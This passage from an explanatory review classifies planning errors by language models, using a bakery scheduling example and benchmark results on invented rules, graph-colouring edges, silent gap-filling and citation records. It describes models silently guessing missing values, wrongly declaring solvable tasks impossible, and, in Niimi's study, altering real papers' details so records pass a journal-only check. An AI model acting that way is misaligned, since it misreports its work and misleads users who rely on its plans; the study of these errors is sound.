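**Output 1** passes the format check but fails the check on named items, because Carla does not appear in the request. Under the older of the two common schemes, she is an extrinsic hallucination, something that the source does not support. The validity check then finds another error, which someone who stopped at the invented name would miss. B runs from 11:00 to 13:00, and neither Ana nor Ben is there for all of it, so replacing Carla with either of them would still leave the schedule invalid.

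The model may have invented Carla because no real employee could cover those hours, but we can't confirm this from the output. "Confabulation" in the gap-filling sense is also a doubtful label here, since the request included all the staffing information the model needed.

**Output 2** contains no invented person or job. The durations are right, C follows A, B ends on time and the jobs do not overlap. The only fault is that Ben starts B at 11:00, an hour before his shift starts. The label "violated hard constraint" is accurate. Whether the fault is also a hallucination is the most disputed of the four questions.

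**Output 3** contains no timetable, so the validity check has to test its claim that no schedule exists. Either of the two valid schedules disproves that claim. Confirming a true claim of this kind takes more work, since someone would have to rule out all 150 combinations. The format check should allow such an answer because some requests are impossible.

The fourth check traces the error to a cooling rule that the manager never gave. The model's arithmetic is correct, since five hours of baking and two one-hour gaps make seven hours, and the oven runs for six. The error should therefore be labelled as an invented rule that led to a false conclusion, not as a mistake in reasoning. Some ovens may well need to cool between jobs, which would make the model's point useful, but the model should have asked about cooling or given a schedule and mentioned the concern.

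**Output 4** satisfies every rule if D takes an hour. The request doesn't give D's length, so the fourth check flags it, and the correct entry for D's duration in the validity check is "can't tell". This is the clearest case of confabulation in the gap-filling sense, and it would still be one if D did take an hour.

The guess also hides the possibility that no valid schedule exists. The other jobs use five of the oven's six hours, so the jobs can't all fit if D takes longer than an hour. A model that wrote "I have assumed that D takes one hour" would have produced the same timetable without hiding this possibility from the manager.

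### Rerunning and rewording a schedule

The tests that repeat or reword a question were designed for factual questions, which usually have one right answer. A request for a schedule may have several, so disagreement between reruns doesn't prove that a schedule is wrong. If the chatbot starts B at 9:00 in five reruns and at 10:00 in the other five, all ten schedules are valid, but the semantic entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. That is slightly higher than the 0.67 for a model that named the right drug target six times and a wrong one four times.

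A better approach is to run the validity check on every rerun and record which rule, if any, it breaks. Suppose seven of ten reruns are valid and Ben starts early in the other three. Those three are wrong and depend only on the random seed, so they fit Farquhar and colleagues' definition of a confabulation. If Ben also started early in the original answer, that error would be a semantic illusion under Kim and colleagues' test, because the model sometimes gets the schedule right. If Ben starts early in every rerun and every rewording, and the model never expresses doubt, the error is neither a confabulation under the first definition nor a semantic illusion under the second test.

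A rewording can list the rules in a different order or put the working hours in a table. It must keep every rule and add no hints such as "remember that Ben isn't there before noon".

Output 4 needs different treatment, because nobody can check a schedule against an unknown duration. The model should ask for D's length or state an assumption, and evaluators should score the reruns on whether it does either. If it gives D one hour in some reruns and thirty minutes in others, it is evidently guessing. But even if ten reruns all give D one hour, that doesn't show that the manager supplied the figure, which evaluators can check by reading the request.

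### Whether breaking a rule is a hallucination

Liu and colleagues use "hallucination" only for a wrong belief about the situation. When an agent's beliefs are correct, they call choosing a bad action a planning error and ignoring the goal an instruction-following error. In their example of a hallucination, an agent has to click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The page has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons, but the agent tries to click "Submit" anyway, as if the button existed.

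By this standard, output 2 is a hallucination if the model believed that Ben starts at 11:00, and a planning error if it had his hours right but failed to apply them. The schedule looks the same either way. One test is to give the model the same request in a new conversation and ask when Ben starts work. If the answer is 11:00, the model has probably misread the request. If the answer is noon, a planning error is more likely, though not certain, because looking up one fact is easier than using it while arranging three jobs. Asking the model why it put Ben there is less reliable because it may give an unfaithful explanation, one that doesn't match how it reached the result.

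Output 2 could be labelled differently under Liu and colleagues' formal rule, which does not depend on what the model believes. The label depends on how one reads "Ben does job B at 11:00". It could be a proposal, which is neither true nor false, or it could imply that Ben is available at 11:00, which is false. Their chess example supports the second reading, because they treat a statement about which captures are possible as true or false, and "Ben can do B at 11:00" is also a claim about what the rules permit. On that reading, output 2 is a hallucination even if the model knew Ben's hours.

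Sun and colleagues avoid the question of belief by sorting errors according to what is wrong with the plan. They list constraint violation and hallucination as separate errors, along with misunderstood goals, incomplete plans, logic errors and misused tools. One plan can have several of these. Output 2 would be a constraint violation, and Output 1 would be both a constraint violation and a hallucination, which matches the results of the five checks.

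Even so, their categories overlap. In the instructions for judging complete plans, using a result that isn't available yet counts as a hallucination, while a missing prerequisite counts as a logic error. In one case, a model had collected predictions such as "5–15 years" and needed to run a tool to turn them into numbers. After reviewing its plan for efficiency, it skipped the tool and used numbers of its own. In their commentary, the model "hallucinates that extraction was already done", but their label for the error is "Logic Error".

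Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) use the word much more broadly in their survey, *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*. They define a reasoning hallucination as a plan that seems plausible but is "logically flawed or unsupported". It may come from misunderstanding the goal, dividing it badly into smaller tasks, or planning one of those tasks poorly. Leaving out a necessary task, adding an irrelevant one and putting tasks in the wrong order all count as causes. Output 2 and the errand plan in which Ben posts a parcel before Ana packs it would both be reasoning hallucinations.

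Few faulty plans fall outside this definition. Lin and colleagues try to separate hallucinations from other errors by saying that hallucinations often arise within the agent and reflect overconfidence. But they also list incomplete user instructions as a cause, and recommend that the agent ask for clarification. That is good advice for output 4, but including incomplete instructions makes it harder to distinguish internal from external causes.

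Some robotics research also uses "hallucination" broadly. In *Prime the search*, Lee, Joo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo plan how a simulated robot should move objects between a kitchen and a hall. Some plans broke a precondition, for instance by putting a plate behind a closed door without first opening the door. The researchers attribute such failures to the model hallucinating responses that depart from its input. They treat a poor grasp of three-dimensional space and incomplete plans as separate problems.

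Their own results suggest that misreading the input may not be the whole explanation. The prompt already listed which objects blocked which others. When the researchers also asked the model to state the likely challenges, their system's success rate on one problem rose from 38% to 96%. This request added no facts about the room, so the model seems to have had the information but needed help using it, which is closer to a planning error in Liu and colleagues' sense. The evidence is indirect, because the system also searches for alternatives when the model's plans fail.

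Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *DIALFORK*, extend the word to conversations that go wrong even if every sentence in them is true. They call this procedural hallucination. Suppose that an agent is supposed to take a booking for a flat viewing. It can go wrong in four ways:

- It follows a different procedure, for example by starting a search for flats.
- It chooses the wrong next step, for example by announcing that the viewing is booked before asking which flat the user wants to see.
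- It pursues a different goal, such as persuading the user to try shared housing.
- A competing instruction interrupts it, so that it keeps asking the user to confirm his name.

The premature booking announcement is a weak example because it is presumably false, so it would also count as a hallucination under an ordinary factual definition. Repeatedly confirming a name is a better example, since nothing the agent says is untrue. It is less clear what calling this a hallucination adds, since "failure to follow the procedure" is more informative.

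To build their test set, Burdisso and colleagues simulated 2,134 conversations that followed the procedure. They replayed each one 16 times, inserting an instruction to deviate in one of the four ways at one of four points. Human annotators who did not know how each conversation had been made rated how well it followed the procedure. For three of the four types, the average rating was 14 out of 100 when the deviation began at the earliest point and 58 when it began at the latest. Conversations with no deviation averaged 94. People can therefore recognise these failures, but we can't tell from these instructed deviations how often agents fail in the same ways unprompted.

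This definition applies to conversations, so it doesn't directly cover output 2, which is a finished schedule. It would cover output 4 if the bakery had instructed the chatbot to ask for any missing duration before making a schedule, because the chatbot would have skipped a required step.

The table applies three of the published definitions to the four outputs. The verdicts follow from those definitions, but the researchers did not assess this example.

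| Output | Liu and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Carla does job B | Hallucination, if the request names all the staff | Hallucination and constraint violation | Hallucination |
| 2. Ben starts before his shift | Planning error if the model knew his hours; the formal rule may still say hallucination | Constraint violation | Hallucination |
| 3. No schedule, because of a cooling rule | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination, if a refusal counts as a plan |
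| 4. D silently gets one hour | Not a hallucination, because D's length is unknown | Hallucination | Hallucination |

Other definitions add to the disagreement over output 2. Huang and colleagues would call it a faithfulness hallucination because it departs from what the user supplied. NIST would call it a confabulation, since its longer entry covers outputs that diverge from the prompt.

There is a practical case for keeping rule-breaking as a separate category. Sun and colleagues had a stronger model criticise the plans of weaker ones, which then revised them. One model's share of correct plans rose from 22% to 43% when the critic received a general request for criticism, and to 60% when it received descriptions of the six error types. The other five models also improved more with the descriptions. These results suggest that a specific label helps to repair a plan, though they don't settle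 which errors should be called "hallucination".

### How often plans break rules or invent facts

The benchmark also gives error rates for twelve models. In its main test of complete plans, each model received a task, such as working out a restaurant bill from photographs, and a list of tools. It had to write the whole plan in advance, without running any tools. There were 1,109 tasks, with an average of about twelve steps. These are the results for five of the models:

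| Model | Correct plans | Constraint violation | Logic error | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 16.7% | 6.9% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 24.4% | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 43.7% | 36.4% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 10.7% | 50.0% | 38.1% | 32.8% |

Across the twelve models, 16.4–50.0% of plans violated constraints and 2.7–32.8% contained hallucinations. Every model broke constraints more often than it hallucinated. Newer models probably make fewer errors of both kinds.

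These figures depend heavily on the definition of hallucination. GPT-5's hallucination rate is 3.8% under the benchmark's own definition. If constraint violations also counted, it would be between 16.4% and 20.2%, depending on how many plans had both errors. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, it could approach 25.5%, the share of GPT-5's plans that were wrong for any reason.

Some of the results support treating constraint violations and hallucinations as distinct errors. GPT-4o violated constraints more often in text-only tasks than in tasks with images (54% against 25%), but hallucinated less often (4% against 22%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern less strongly. If both errors had a single cause, one would expect them to rise and fall together. This evidence is only suggestive, because the pattern did not hold for every model and the tasks with images differed in other ways.

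The low rates should be read with some caution because a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, assigned the labels. On 720 examples that people had also labelled, its labels matched theirs for 92% of decisions about whether a plan was correct and about 90% of those about error types. Both figures fell to about 81% when the model had no reference answer. A hallucination rate of 2.7% is small compared with that level of disagreement. Having a reference answer did not seem to make the model mark other valid plans as wrong, since its verdict matched the human one on 93% of the 54 correct outputs that differed from the reference.

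In a separate test of a problem like the one in output 4, Sun and colleagues rewrote 100 tasks so that they depended on information the model could not obtain, such as an email address mentioned in a phone call. A model passed if it declined the task or asked for the missing information. The pass rate was 65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 40% for GPT-5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6% for the weakest model. The models did better when the request contained an explicit conflict, such as requiring a tool described as out of service in the same request, and declined 60–80% of the time.

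A model failed if it invented a value, put a placeholder where the email address should go, or wrote a generic plan that ignored the problem. A placeholder at least lets the user see that something is missing, whereas an invented duration of one hour for job D looks just like the durations the manager supplied.

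## Plans that rest on invented facts or rules

A model can also get a plan wrong when the request contains everything it needs. The bakery manager gave the chatbot a complete list of rules, but it refused to make a schedule because of a cooling rule that wasn't on the list. The most careful measurements of this kind of error use a puzzle called graph colouring, which is equivalent to a small scheduling problem.

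### Graph colouring as scheduling

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, and a set of lines, called edges, that each join two of the points. Colouring a graph means giving every vertex a colour so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. If the vertices are meetings, the colours are time slots and an edge means that two meetings share an attendee, a valid colouring is a timetable without clashes.

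Four meetings, A, B, C and D, must fit into two slots, morning and afternoon. A clashes with B, B with C, and C with D, and meetings that clash can't share a slot. Putting A and C in the morning and B and D in the afternoon works. Suppose a model adds a clash between A and C. A, B and C would then need three different slots, so the model concludes that no timetable exists. That conclusion follows from the clashes the model used, but one of them is invented.

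Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, found this error in every model whose reasoning they could examine. They tested six reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long text called a chain of thought before they answer. The main test asked whether four colours were enough to colour each of 500 eight-vertex graphs. The correct answer was yes for 306 graphs and no for 194.

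Each problem came in two wordings. The "Math" wording listed edges between vertices numbered 0 to 7. The "Friends" wording listed friendships among eight people, from Alice to Heather, who were going to a party and did not want to wear the same colour shirt as a friend. Every model answered each problem five times in each wording, for 5,000 answers per model. The pair's earlier paper, *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (2025), supplied the problems and the answers from o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

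In most errors, the model declared a colourable graph impossible to colour. Invalid colourings were much rarer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, making errors on more than 10% of the colourable problems in the Math wording and more than 20% in the Friends wording. At their highest effort settings, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made no errors in the Math wording. In the Friends wording, o3-mini made two and Grok 3 Mini made five.

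### Whether the invented edge explains the answer

Heyman and Zylberberg noticed that DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought sometimes included edges that were not in the prompt. They wrote programs to search the models' text for such edges and checked the results by hand. For each wrong answer of "impossible", they checked whether the answer would be correct if the invented edges existed. In the example with four meetings, an invented clash between A and C would make "impossible" correct. An invented clash between A and D would not, because those two meetings are already in different slots in the original timetable.

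The share of false "impossible" answers that met the criterion varied enormously:

| Model and wording | Would be correct if the invented edges existed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Friends | 15 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Math | 33 of 39 |
| Grok 3 Mini (low effort), Math | 17 of 143 |

Invented edges therefore account for most of DeepSeek-R1's errors in this test but few of Grok's. The Gemini figure is less reliable than it looks because the 16 errors may not be independent. Gemini sometimes gave the same answer, word for word, when a problem was repeated. Its chain of thought is also hidden, so the search had to rely on the explanation that came with its answer.

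Meeting the criterion is evidence that the extra edge caused the answer "impossible", but not proof, because the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Any argument that a colourable graph can't be coloured must contain a mistake, so a model that had reached "impossible" for another reason might produce an extra edge while justifying it. Some answers will also meet the criterion by chance, since a graph with many edges may have several places where one more would make colouring impossible.

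The invented edges followed a pattern that made a better test possible. In the Math wording, models most often invented the edge between vertices 6 and 7, the two with the highest numbers. In the Friends wording, they most often invented the friendship between George and Heather, the last two names. The process that generated the graphs was no more likely to include these edges than others.

For their third experiment, Heyman and Zylberberg made two new sets of 400 colourable graphs, all with 20 to 23 edges. Every graph in the first set had at least one missing edge that would make colouring impossible if added. In the second set, the edge between vertices 6 and 7 was always such an edge. A model that tends to invent that edge should fail more often on the second set, and the final answers alone are enough to test this prediction. For almost every model and wording, error rates were higher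 on the first new set than on the original colourable problems, and higher still on the second.

The second rise is more informative, because the graphs in both new sets have the same numbers of edges. The second set might still simply be harder, if its sampling method favours graphs with very few valid colourings. But in another of their comparisons, between graphs with equal numbers of edges, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 made fewer errors on those that are harder to colour without backtracking, which makes this explanation less likely. This result also undercut the earlier paper's conclusion that the models' main weakness was in exploring possibilities. A cleaner control would have been to renumber the vertices in the second set so that the critical edge fell elsewhere.

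More reasoning effort reduced the problem but did not remove it. The high-effort versions of o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini were also tested on 500 graphs with twelve vertices and six colours. They were wrong in at most a few per cent of cases, again usually by labelling a colourable graph uncolourable. Most of these errors met the criterion, but only 9 of Grok's 24 errors in the Math wording did. The most frequently invented edge again joined the last two vertices.

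An invented edge is an intrinsic hallucination under the older of the two common schemes, because it contradicts a list that the prompt presents as complete. It is not "confabulation" in the gap-filling sense, since the list has no gap. Heyman and Zylberberg suggest instead that the models may not properly distinguish the prompt from their own unfinished reasoning, so they could make a slip in that reasoning and later treat it as given.

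### Facts that the model leaves out

Heyman and Zylberberg did not search for omitted edges, because it is hard to tell from a text that its writer has ignored something. They infer that omitted edges were much less common than invented ones. This fits the low number of invalid colourings, since omissions would probably cause such errors. But a model can check a finished colouring against the list of edges and correct it, while a model that answers "impossible" has no colouring to check. Omissions may therefore have been common but easier to repair.

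In a different task, omissions were the main cause of false "impossible" answers. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, asked models to find a path between two vertices of a graph. They read DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought for 20 problems on which it wrongly reported that there was no path and 20 on which it gave an incorrect path:

| Mistake in the reasoning | False "no path" | Incorrect path |
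|---|---|---|
| Left out a necessary edge along the way | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Left out one of the edges at the start | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Invented an edge | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Some chains contained more than one mistake. The graphs were also far larger than those in the colouring test, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

The two studies' findings are consistent because edges play different roles in the two tasks. An edge in a colouring problem is a prohibition, so adding one can make a solvable problem look unsolvable. Leaving out an edge can do the same in path-finding, where edges are permitted moves. Schedules contain both prohibitions and permissions, so a chatbot could wrongly refuse the bakery's request because it invented a cooling rule or because it overlooked that Ben works in the afternoon.

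### What models from 2026 do

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the colouring test on newer models. It has 329 problems of 39 types, including graph colouring, and uses a solver (a program that searches for solutions exactly) to establish which ones have a solution. Without tools, GPT-5.5 got 66.9% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 18.5%. With a Python environment that included solvers, they got 80.9% and 70.5%. Models without tools sometimes declared a problem unsolvable after failing to find a solution, and often claimed that a solution existed but gave an invalid one.

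Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran without extended reasoning, mostly made the second mistake. It recognised only 16.8% of the unsolvable problems, so its bias was the opposite of the one in the colouring test. Pati and colleagues kept only problems that at least one leading model had failed, so the scores are lower than they would be on an ordinary sample. They did not count invented rules, so we can't tell from the results how many errors came from misstating the problem.

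*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models without tools on 1,132 scheduling problems, including nurse rosters, university timetables and factory jobs. GPT-5.5 produced a valid schedule 55.9% of the time, and the average across all the models was 15.2%. Many of the problems have hundreds of constraints, and the scoring counted broken rules, not invented ones.

One of their experiments, still relevant to how models misstate a request, changed only the order of the constraints, which should make no difference. For five of the models, including GPT-5.4, the rate of broken rules changed more than it did between random orders. GPT-5.5's typical change was zero. Rameshkumar and colleagues found a similar effect with simple chains of vertices, where every model did almost perfectly if the prompt followed the order of the path. The invented edge between the last two vertices may be a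 related problem, since the prompts in the colouring test listed edges in numerical order. It is hard to say whether the vertices' high numbers or the edge's late position in the list mattered.

### Rules borrowed from a familiar problem

Some invented rules seem to come from better-known versions of the same problem. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) tested models that write programs for solvers. One of its problems asks for a shopping trip that may skip places where there is nothing to buy, but GPT-5.3-Codex used a template for a tour that visits every city. The paper describes this as naming the problem before reading it. The added requirement to visit every place made some solvable cases impossible.

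A vague remark can have a similar effect. *When Words Change the Model* (2025) added a sentence to a problem about arranging panels, warning that some arrangements might not be feasible because of "occasional misalignment in the cutting process". Claude 4 and GPT-4 added constraints to deal with misalignment. DeepSeek-R1 did not, on the grounds that the request gave no specific constraints. This case is closer to gap-filling than the shopping trip is, because the added sentence hints at a rule without stating it.

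A solver's output does not show that a rule was invented. If the program includes an invented requirement to visit every city, the solver can correctly report that the program has no solution, which is easy to mistake for a fact about the original request. An omitted rule is harder to notice because the solver still returns a schedule labeled optimal.

*OptArgus* (2026) looks for added and missing rules by comparing each rule in the request with the constraints in the program. It classes omitted rules as "constraint hallucinations" too, even though nothing has been invented. "Added rule" and "missing rule" are clearer labels because they show whether to delete a constraint or add one.

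### Questions about a world the program knows

An agent needs to keep track of surroundings that change as it works. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HalluWorld* with the definition from their earlier framework, under which a claim that is false in the reference world is a hallucination. They used chess positions, computer terminal logs, and small maps with doors, fires and floods. A program checked the answers against the recorded state.

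These are the hallucination rates for two models with extended reasoning:

| What the question required | GPT-5.5, maps | Claude Opus 4.6, maps | GPT-5.5, terminal | Claude Opus 4.6, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a fact in view | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| Remembering earlier facts | 5.9% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Working out causes and effects | 25.3% | 25.2% | 0.9% | 10.4% |
| Recognising that the answer can't be known | 0.1% | 3.4% | 23.1% | 39.4% |

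Only the first two rows measure how often a model misstates something it has been shown, and GPT-5.5 rarely did so. The 25% in the third row comes from questions such as which squares a flood will have covered a few steps later, and many researchers would call a wrong answer a reasoning error. The high terminal figures in the last row come from cases where information was missing and the models filled it in instead of reporting that they couldn't tell.

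Written text could override what a model had observed. On one map, Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning hallucinated on 28.4% of questions, and on 42.0% when the map also had a notice board with accurate information. In chess, GPT-5.5's hallucination rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0% when the prompt included a line of notation that contradicted the board. Pasting an outdated timetable above the current one may cause the same kind of error.

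More reasoning did not always help. It cut GPT-5.5's rate in chess from 48.3% to 0.3%, but it raised Claude Opus 4.6's rate on cause-and-effect questions about the maps from 20.1% to 25.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of thought gives a model more chances to make up intermediate states, which resembles the invented edges.

### Actions on things that are not there

HalluWorld's main tests score answers to questions, so they don't show whether an agent would act on its mistakes. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested actions directly in *MIRAGE-Bench*. They ran agents on websites, office software and programming tasks, found moments when a hallucination was likely, and froze the situation just before the agent's next step. They then gave different models the same instructions, history and current screen, and had each model choose that step.

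In one case, an agent has to send password messages to two colleagues, Mike and Mark. It messages Mike, then tries to open Mark's chat, but the click fails and the screen still shows Mike's. The agent continues as if Mark's chat had opened and sends Mark's password information to Mike. The screen contained the evidence the agent needed to avoid this mistake, as Zhang and colleagues required of every snapshot in their test.

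They count an action as hallucinated if it does not fit the agent's instructions, history or surroundings, such as clicking a button that doesn't exist. If the agent opens the wrong page because it planned poorly, they count that as a wrong action but not a hallucinated one. The boundary is less clear when an agent breaks a rule, because they also count actions that exceed the task's constraints as not fitting the instructions. Ben's early start at the bakery could therefore be either.

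Among the models with complete results, hallucination rates ranged from 29.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. Impossible goals, such as filling in a field that the page doesn't have, were especially difficult, and GPT-4o hallucinated in 59.3% of these cases. Pop-up advertisements rarely misled most models. Zhang and colleagues chose situations that tend to cause hallucination, so these percentages don't indicate how often agents hallucinate in ordinary use. The models are also old, and the language model that judged the actions agreed with human annotators on only about 76% of a sample of 160.

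*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), a newer test from a different group, measures how well models track changes. A model receives the current state of a system, an action and the code that carries it out, and must predict both the message the system returns and its new state. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, were almost always right about the state when the action changed nothing, but when it changed something, they predicted the new state exactly in only 10–23% of cases. Some changes, such as timestamps, were impossible to predict, so these scores understate the models' ability. More worryingly, for actions that made at least three changes, four of the models still produced exactly the right message in 50–64% of the cases where they got the new state wrong, so an agent reading the message would have had no sign of the error.

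Definitions of a hallucinated action also differ. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) counts an action as hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time left to finish the task. This definition covers patching a vulnerability that doesn't exist. It also covers shutting down a real component that has nothing to do with the incident, even though that action doesn't rest on anything invented.

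In the part of their benchmark on single steps, Sun and colleagues count a step as hallucinated if it calls a nonexistent tool or refers to nonexistent data. They count a step that needs a result the agent hasn't obtained yet as a logic error, which they don't do in the part on complete plans.

### What each check can catch

A format check catches very few of these errors. "Impossible" was a permitted answer in the colouring test, and a command to click a missing button can be well-formed.

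Checking the names catches more errors. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) prevents a model from writing anything outside the task's allowed format and vocabulary, which rules out unknown objects. This would have kept Carla out of the bakery's schedule, but neither this restriction nor the check on named items would stop an invented friendship between George and Heather, because both names are allowed.

| Fault | Do all the named items exist? | What exposes the fault |
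|---|---|---|
| A click on a missing button | No | A list of the buttons on the current page |
| An invented friendship between George and Heather | Yes | The list of friendships in the request |
| A rule that the trip must visit every city | Yes | The rules in the request |
| Mark's message in Mike's chat | Yes | The name on the current screen |
| "Impossible", with no reason given | Nothing to check | A valid schedule |

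Finding most of these faults requires comparing the output with the request or with the current state of the environment. For a schedule, a user can ask the model to list every rule and conflict it used, then look for each one in the request. A second model could do the comparison, although models that check plans also make mistakes. The list may not reflect how the first model reached its answer, so if that model refuses to produce a schedule, the user still needs to search separately for a valid one.

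## Plans that fill gaps, bend facts or wrongly report success

A plan can also go wrong because the request leaves out information and the model fills it in, as when the chatbot gave job D one hour. Of the errors in plans, this is the closest to confabulation in the gap-filling sense, although most researchers who study it use other terms.

### Requests with something missing

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, which have more than one reading, from underspecified ones, which are clear but leave out something the model needs. Ambiguity shows in the wording but a missing value does not, so a model can assume a likely value without asking and answer with confidence.

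Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested this with research agents, which search the web and write long reports. They took questions from three existing test sets and removed the scope, the technical terms, the user's stated preferences, or all the details of these kinds that a question contained. This is how the agents responded when all such details were gone, with each range covering the three test sets:

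| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

The last column somewhat overstates the problem, because a shortened question can still be a sensible one. One original question was about using an inhaled drug, tranexamic acid, to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the shortened version left out the surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about coughing up blood and bleeding in the lungs. Its score against the original question's marking scheme fell from 0.83 to 0.42, but someone who had asked only the shorter question might have been satisfied with the answer.

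Wen and colleagues conclude that missing detail does not cause more hallucination, because the share of cited documents that supported the agents' claims did not change significantly. That share was already low on complete questions, at about 50% for DR Tulu and 71% for GPT-5.4. They describe the agents as filling in missing information from "learned priors", which is a form of gap-filling.

In three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more marks than answers without one. This may be because the agents stated assumptions mainly when a request was hard to interpret. The marks also don't reflect that stating an assumption lets the user correct it.

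Guessing matters more when an agent can act on the guess. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task is complete and the other has a single change that should make the agent stop, such as a missing detail or conflicting constraints. An agent gets credit only if it acts on the complete version and declines or asks about the altered one, so an agent that always acts scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%.

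Researchers disagree about what an agent may do instead of asking. *AbstentionBench* (2025) accepts an answer that covers several possibilities, but *AgentAbstain* fails an agent that carries out the action while expressing doubt. An agent that booked the bakery's oven with the note "I have assumed that D takes one hour" would fail under *AgentAbstain*.

Sometimes a guess is the better choice. *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction* (2026) works out when, for a task in which a model builds block structures from instructions that often omit the number of blocks. The scoring amounts to ten points for a correct structure, minus ten for a wrong one, and five off for asking a question. If a guess is right with probability *p*, its expected score is

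$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

Asking is worth five points if the answer guarantees success, so guessing is better only when *p* is above 75%. The system usually guesses by copying the height of a neighbouring stack or assuming three blocks. These guesses are right about 65% of the time and earn three points on average, so asking is better. Ordinary requests don't come with a scoring rule, and *LHAW* (2026) finds that agents on long tasks lack reliable ways to notice missing information or to judge when a question is worth the interruption.

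### Requests that nobody could meet

If a request is impossible because its rules conflict, the model has all the information it needs to find out. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on 50 planning tasks written in ordinary language, each backed by a formal description that a program could check. Ten were impossible, for example because the destination city had no truck. Each model attempted every task under nine set-ups. The models recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). They wrongly declared that no plan existed in only one of 1,440 attempts at the solvable tasks.

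This is the opposite of the bias that Heyman and Zylberberg found in graph colouring, where reasoning models often called solvable problems impossible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately chose older models without built-in reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Newer models recognise impossible requests much more often. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025), GPT-5.1 at low reasoning effort correctly identified 94.5% of unsolvable puzzles but got only 38.5% of the solvable ones right. A model that leaned towards answering "unsolvable" could produce the same pattern, so the two figures need to be read together.

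In *TREK* (2026), a test of travel planning, GPT-5.6 correctly refused 97.0% of impossible trips, and its output was free of hallucination on 94.9% of tasks. Despite rarely hallucinating, it produced a fully feasible plan for only 46.2% of the 533 solvable trips, mostly because its plans did not meet every stated and implied need of the traveller.

### Fewer broken rules but more false records

Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked models without a search tool to name ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics, such as diffusion models and federated learning. These lists were hard to complete from memory because many of the best-known papers on these topics appeared at conferences or as preprints, not in journals. The models had to fill in every field, including volume and page numbers, and could add no explanation, so they had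 no easy way to return a shorter list and mark it as incomplete. Each record included a confidence score, but Niimi does not report the scores.

Niimi ran GPT-5.2 with reasoning off and at medium effort, and Gemini 3 Flash at its minimal and high thinking levels. Each of these four set-ups produced 250 records. Twenty students looked up the titles on Google Scholar, and Niimi checked the results and sorted the errors into three groups:

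- **Constraint violation:** a real paper under its real venue, which is not a journal.
- **Distortion:** a real paper with its details changed so that it looks like a journal article.
- **Fabrication:** a paper that doesn't exist.

| | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | Gemini 3 Flash, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
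| Distortion | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Fabrication | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| None of these | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

(The last row is what remains after subtracting the others. Niimi also gives the 8.0% as 8.8%, but the count of 20 records in 250 supports the lower figure.)

Without reasoning, the models mostly listed real papers and broke the rule. One record gave the correct conference proceedings and page numbers for Informer, a well-known paper on forecasting. With reasoning, a model moved a similar paper, Autoformer, from the NeurIPS conference to an IEEE journal and made up a volume, issue and page range to match. Another record described a nonexistent review of "privacy-preserving knowledge distillation". Of the 57 papers the models invented when reasoning, 25 were surveys. Niimi points out that adding "survey" or "review" to almost any topic gives a believable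 title.

An editor who checks only whether each record names a journal would see GPT-5.2's failures drop from about 75% to 13% when it reasons, but would miss the rise in distorted or fabricated records from 12.8% to 21.6%. Gemini's share of such records rises from 12.8% to 24.8%. A correctly cited conference paper fails this check. If the model replaces the conference with a journal, the record passes but becomes false, and a quick search may not expose the error because the title and authors are real.

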